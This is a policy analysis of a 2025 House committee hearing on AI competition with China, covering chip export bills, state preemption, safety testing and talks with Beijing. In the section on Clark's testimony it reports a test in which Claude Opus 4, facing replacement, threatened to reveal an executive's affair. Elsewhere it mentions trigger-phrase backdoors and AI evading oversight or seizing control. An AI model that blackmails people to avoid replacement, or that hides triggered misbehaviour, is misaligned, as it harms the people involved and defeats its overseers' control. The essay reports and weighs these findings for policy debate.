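Since Mahnken testified, Washington has moved both toward and away from tighter chip controls. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) reported that the Senate voted in October 2025 to make Nvidia and its rival AMD give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Nvidia then lobbied, with White House support, to strip the measure from the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), an article for a Pakistani technology site that draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. Washington still allows Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case, although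 Nvidia has stopped selling them there. The company made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. Mahnken had told Neal Dunn that it would be a mistake to let the free market rule, and quoted a line he attributed to Lenin about capitalists selling the noose that would hang them. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the Senate measure, seems to share that worry.

Banks is now promoting the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A companion bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line. That bill is the kind of answer Hinson was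 looking for and applies controls where Mahnken's nuclear comparison is strongest. But it relies on pressure as well as persuasion, and ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

**The Chip Security Act** is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Congressman Bill Huizenga. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In May the Senate passed a separate bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Senator Warner's office in *Warner, Rounds Legislation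 to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval the Chip Security, AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts needed to be included. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that on the same day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December it had not passed this one.

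The Chip Security Act has become more flexible than the location-verification bill Moolenaar described in 2025. The version the House committee passed would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic audits of the buyer's premises, and give it up to a year to impose them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sensible, and the department could address it by choosing location checks or ordering surprise visits. Mahnken's testimony probably had little to do with the bill's progress, since Moolenaar was already promoting it when the hearing began and Mahnken never mentioned it.

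In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on cloud services that Beall recommended. Faisal says the AI Overwatch Act would also cover Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Senators were still worried about this loophole in December 2026, which suggests that it remained open 18 months after Beall raised it.

The No Adversarial AI Act would keep Chinese and Russian models out of federal agencies. Krishnamoorthi's main argument for it was that DeepSeek stores its users' data in China. Mowshowitz pointed out that this does not apply to an agency that downloads the model and runs it on its own computers. Someone could still have trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, and Clark said it would take one of Anthropic's teams a month to test a model for that.

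By November 2026 the argument had spread beyond federal agencies. The Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They also wanted the country to build up its own open models. According to Chan, the White House had recognised the same weakness in its AI Action Plan a month after Mahnken testified. But Raschka calculated that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was still about three months behind Kimi.

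## How did he differ from Clark and Beall on safety, regulation and talks with China?

All three witnesses wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, restrict its access to advanced chips and use more AI in government. They disagreed about what might go wrong, how soon, and whether China could help prevent it.

| | Mahnken | Clark | Beall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Losing to China through fear or carelessness | Misuse, and AI acting in ways its makers did not intend | Losing control of superintelligence |
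| AI timelines | Unpredictable | "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Uncertain, perhaps several years |
| Safety versus speed | Too much stress on safety would slow the country | No trade-off so far | Sensible rules now may prevent harsh ones later |
| Federal and state rules | Some regulation; no position on the moratorium | Federal framework; states keep the option until then | Federal rules that override state ones |
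| Export controls | Extremely important but not enough | Strengthen them | Close the gaps, including cloud access |
| Dealings with China | Outcompete it; lead allies first | Outcompete it; no talks proposed | Outcompete it, but consider narrow talks on superintelligence |

### One race or two

Clark (2025) wrote in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that "powerful AI", which he compared to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. He warned that people could misuse such systems, for example to make biological weapons, and that the systems could do things their makers never intended. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In some scenarios, the model threatened to reveal the affair.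 Clark said models from every major lab behaved similarly in tests.

The period Clark named has now begun, and his timing looks accurate, at least in cybersecurity. According to Rep. Ted Lieu in his office's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, could hack so well that the Commerce Department used export-control powers to restrict access to them. Clark had recommended export restrictions on certain model weights.

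Beall described two races, the familiar one for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. He called the second "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the AI they had built.

Mahnken discussed only the first race. When Neal Dunn asked him what mistakes Congress might make in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, he talked about markets and regulation. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, later asked the panel to say in writing whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, with consequences for everyone. Mahnken's account of the competition does not include that possibility. He treated Chinese AI as dangerous because it serves the party well or because it misleads the generals.

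Mahnken asked for no testing of AI, although a government that can't predict a technology has more reason to measure it. He could reply that nobody can predict where AI is going, and a strategist without technical training was probably wise not to forecast. But Beall started from the same uncertainty. He told the committee that no one knew when such systems would arrive, concluded that Congress urgently needed data, and proposed a classified programme to test AI for loss of control and for use as a weapon. Clark wanted more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with AI companies under voluntary agreements.

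### Does safety cost speed?

Dusty Johnson suggested to Clark that safety and speed were conflicting values. Clark disagreed, saying he saw no trade-off "so far", according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP. He argued that airbags and seat belts had enlarged the market for cars, and that reliable AI would likewise attract customers to American products.

The comparison works well for reliability, which customers pay for, but less well for biological weapons, because an airbag protects the people in the car, while a model that refuses to help a terrorist mostly protects strangers. Clark sounded less certain later that morning, when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require outside verification. Clark said this illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", and that it was too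 early to decide because the tests had yet to be designed. He hoped to have them within a year. By his own forecast, that would have left Congress about six months to make them compulsory before powerful AI arrived. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Clark should simply have answered yes.

Johnson then asked Mahnken whether prioritising safety "to too great a degree" could inhibit speed. "Absolutely," Mahnken said, adding that he worried more that Americans would tie themselves in knots over everything that could happen. As Mowshowitz pointed out, the claim was obviously true as Johnson had phrased it, since "too great a degree" already implies excess. The exchange did not establish that any existing safety measure was excessive.

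Clark gave the most concrete figure for delay in the testimony when he wrote that buying AI through intermediaries adds 4 to 24 months to a government acquisition. He suggested that agencies buy directly from the labs, and that security reviewers approve whole families of models so that each new version would not need months of fresh review. His company, Anthropic, sells to the government and would gain from both changes. Still, Mahnken's call for a demand signal lacked this kind of detail, and Clark's figure suggests that Mahnken should have worried at least as much about paperwork as about fear.

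Beall made a different argument for some caution. He told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that what matters is the two countries' relative speed, so America can keep its lead partly by slowing China down. He also blamed the weakness of American nuclear energy on a hands-off approach that may have led to an accident and then to massive overregulation. Clark feared a similar reaction if an AI accident came before a federal framework. If they are right, a modest rule now could save time later. Mahnken also mentioned the nuclear revolution, but he took it to show that a country can acknowledge terrible dangers and still move forward responsibly. He did not say what acting responsibly would require of an AI company.

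### Who should write the rules?

Mahnken warned Dunn against both overregulation, which he feared would stifle American enterprise, and letting the free market rule. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, took this as a call for balance, but Mahnken did not say how Congress could tell when it had struck that balance.

LaHood asked all three about the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Mahnken took no position, but complained that too much of the conversation about AI was about the bad things that could happen. Beall said that thousands of state bills would slow companies down, but that polls showed the public wanted federal guardrails. Ideally, he wanted federal rules that would preempt, or override, state law. Clark also wanted a federal framework, but he told Moulton that without one the country should keep the option of acting at the state level. He came closest to opposing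 the moratorium, which would have removed state rules without supplying federal ones.

Two days after the hearing, Congress still seemed poised to pursue the moratorium, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Its supporters had rebranded it as a "temporary pause", but several Republican senators wanted it removed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by a Democrat and a Republican that struck it from the budget bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. President Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reported.

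Republican lawmakers tried again that November to stop states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on when federal rules override state ones. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. But six months after the executive order, states were increasingly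 passing AI rules, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Congress has been looking for a narrower compromise. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June 2026. It would have barred state laws on developing AI models, including requirements to test them before release, but allowed state laws on how people use AI. The Center Square reported that leaders of both parties gave a bipartisan proposal a chilly response that month.

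In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, including Trahan. It would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also stop states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, so it is roughly the exchange Beall wanted. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a weaker form of preemption that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Her version may matter more than Obernolte's because Democrats take over the House in January 2027. As of late November 2026, Congress had not settled the question LaHood asked.

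Another proposal from the hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act, has made less visible progress. He told the witnesses he was working on the bill, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He had not yet introduced it when a supporter wrote an undated forum post, *YOU get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress!* Mowshowitz liked the aim but objected that no one knows how to make AGI do either thing.

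Nathaniel Moran, who had asked the witnesses about AI that does its own research, has since backed bills whose requirements companies can meet. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Beall endorsed the bill, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", which is close to Clark's argument about airbags. PYMNTS reported that Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight.

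### Talks with China

Moulton wanted an international agreement, like the Geneva Conventions, to limit the most extreme uses of AI. He asked Mahnken which norms should be non-negotiable. Mahnken said the world was "so far from that" because of uncertainty about how AI would develop. Moulton, short of time, cut in to ask for first steps instead. Mahnken said America should lead its allies and other like-minded countries towards a democratic approach.

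Starting with allies is sensible because they are more likely to agree and can make a common position harder for Beijing to ignore. But it doesn't answer Moulton, who was asking how to restrain China. Mahnken could have given a better answer. His fear that China's officers would let algorithms decide suggests an obvious norm that people must make the gravest military decisions. Seven months earlier, President Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement had no means of verification and covered only one decision, but it shows that not every agreement with China was premature, despite the uncertainty about AI.

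Beall was the only witness to propose talks with Beijing, and he went further in writing than in his spoken testimony. In his written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis and suggested that "we may need a treaty". He left out all three points when he spoke. He told members that the country should consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, though he said he was not suggesting sending Facebook friend requests. He added that with proper verification there "could be room for a discussion".

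A month earlier, Beall (2025) had gone further in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, telling a conference audience that America probably needed a "grand bargain with the Chinese" and should prepare options as drastic as nationalising AI development. His view of the danger was much the same both times, so he was probably adjusting his remedies to a committee whose purpose is to compete with China. Mahnken's answer to a dangerous race was to win it, whereas Beall thought that nobody could win one of the two races. Members who heard only Beall's spoken testimony could have missed how much the two men disagreed.

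### China's conversation about risk

Mahnken told Johnson he suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI. His case for speed relies on this suspicion, because the United States loses less by being cautious if China is cautious too.

The suspicion was wrong. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies whose public services could sway opinion to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms. In November 2023, China joined the United States in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of serious, even catastrophic, harm from advanced AI. In September 2024, TC260, a Chinese standards committee, published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It lists risks including AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from people, which is very close to what worried Beall. Two months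 before the hearing, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities.

In July 2025, the month after the testimony, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. TC260 expanded its own framework in September. Takagi found that PLA authors had been expressing doubts about military AI since at least 2023.

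A narrower version of Mahnken's suspicion is easier to defend. The party limits public debate, and many of its AI rules exist to control political content. Clark wrote that DeepSeek, unlike American frontier labs, had published no policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous abilities. When Anthropic asked DeepSeek's updated R1 model 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, it refused only four, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. The test was small and run by a competitor, and the Claude models answered about half the questions, but the difference is large. Clark said the main safeguard Anthropic could find in DeepSeek's models was conformity with party doctrine.

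Beall's proposal has more promise than Mahnken's remark would suggest, because Chinese officials and researchers do discuss the risks and there are people in China to talk to. But at least one leading Chinese company was doing little about those risks, which gives American negotiators a reason to insist on verification.

### Which country trusts more?

Mahnken told Johnson that to avoid being slowed by safety, America should "lean on our culture", because it has a high-trust society. The usual survey evidence suggests the opposite. In the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, more than 60 per cent of Chinese respondents said in 2018 that most people can be trusted, compared with 37 per cent of Americans in 2017.

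Researchers disagree about what such answers mean. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) found that people in China and other Confucian societies tend to think of a narrower circle when they hear "most people", so the question exaggerates their trust in strangers. Fear may also distort answers about politics. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that support for the party exceeded 90 per cent when people were asked directly, but fell to between 50 and 70 per cent with a method that hides individual answers. These findings make China's high scores doubtful, but they give no reason to think America's should be higher. In 2024 Pew found that only 22 per cent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time.

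Mahnken may have meant that China's rulers don't trust their people. The party's censorship and surveillance are better evidence of that than any poll. But if he meant that, the claim adds little to calling China authoritarian, and it has no bearing on whether Americans trust one another.

Trust in AI itself matters more for adoption. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, reported in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, against 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the country as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller. If Americans are this wary, their culture won't lead them to adopt AI despite worries about safety, as Mahnken hoped it would. Clark's view that safer products would win customers fits the evidence better.

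### How the press reported him

Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* made Mahnken sound more hostile to regulation than he was. It quoted his "other concern", overregulation, but omitted his first, leaving AI to the free market. It also followed Johnson's question to Clark about safety and speed with Mahnken's answer to a later question, omitting Clark's denial of a trade-off between the two. It turned Mahnken's suspicion about China into a statement that China "likely has no such fears".

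Mowshowitz reported both missteps but took the first to mean insufficient export controls. Mahnken had not mentioned export controls in that answer, and Moulton understood him to mean a failure to regulate at all. Mowshowitz's reading is probably better, because Mahnken was complaining that a competitor takes advantage of the free market, and he illustrated this with the line about the noose. If so, Mahnken was more willing to restrict what American companies sell to China than how they build AI at home, and Moulton overestimated how much the two of them agreed.

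Transformer did not mention Mahnken. It quoted no witnesses, and it mentioned Beall only because members addressed him by name. It focused on how seriously Congress had begun to take AGI, and Mahnken had said almost nothing about AGI.
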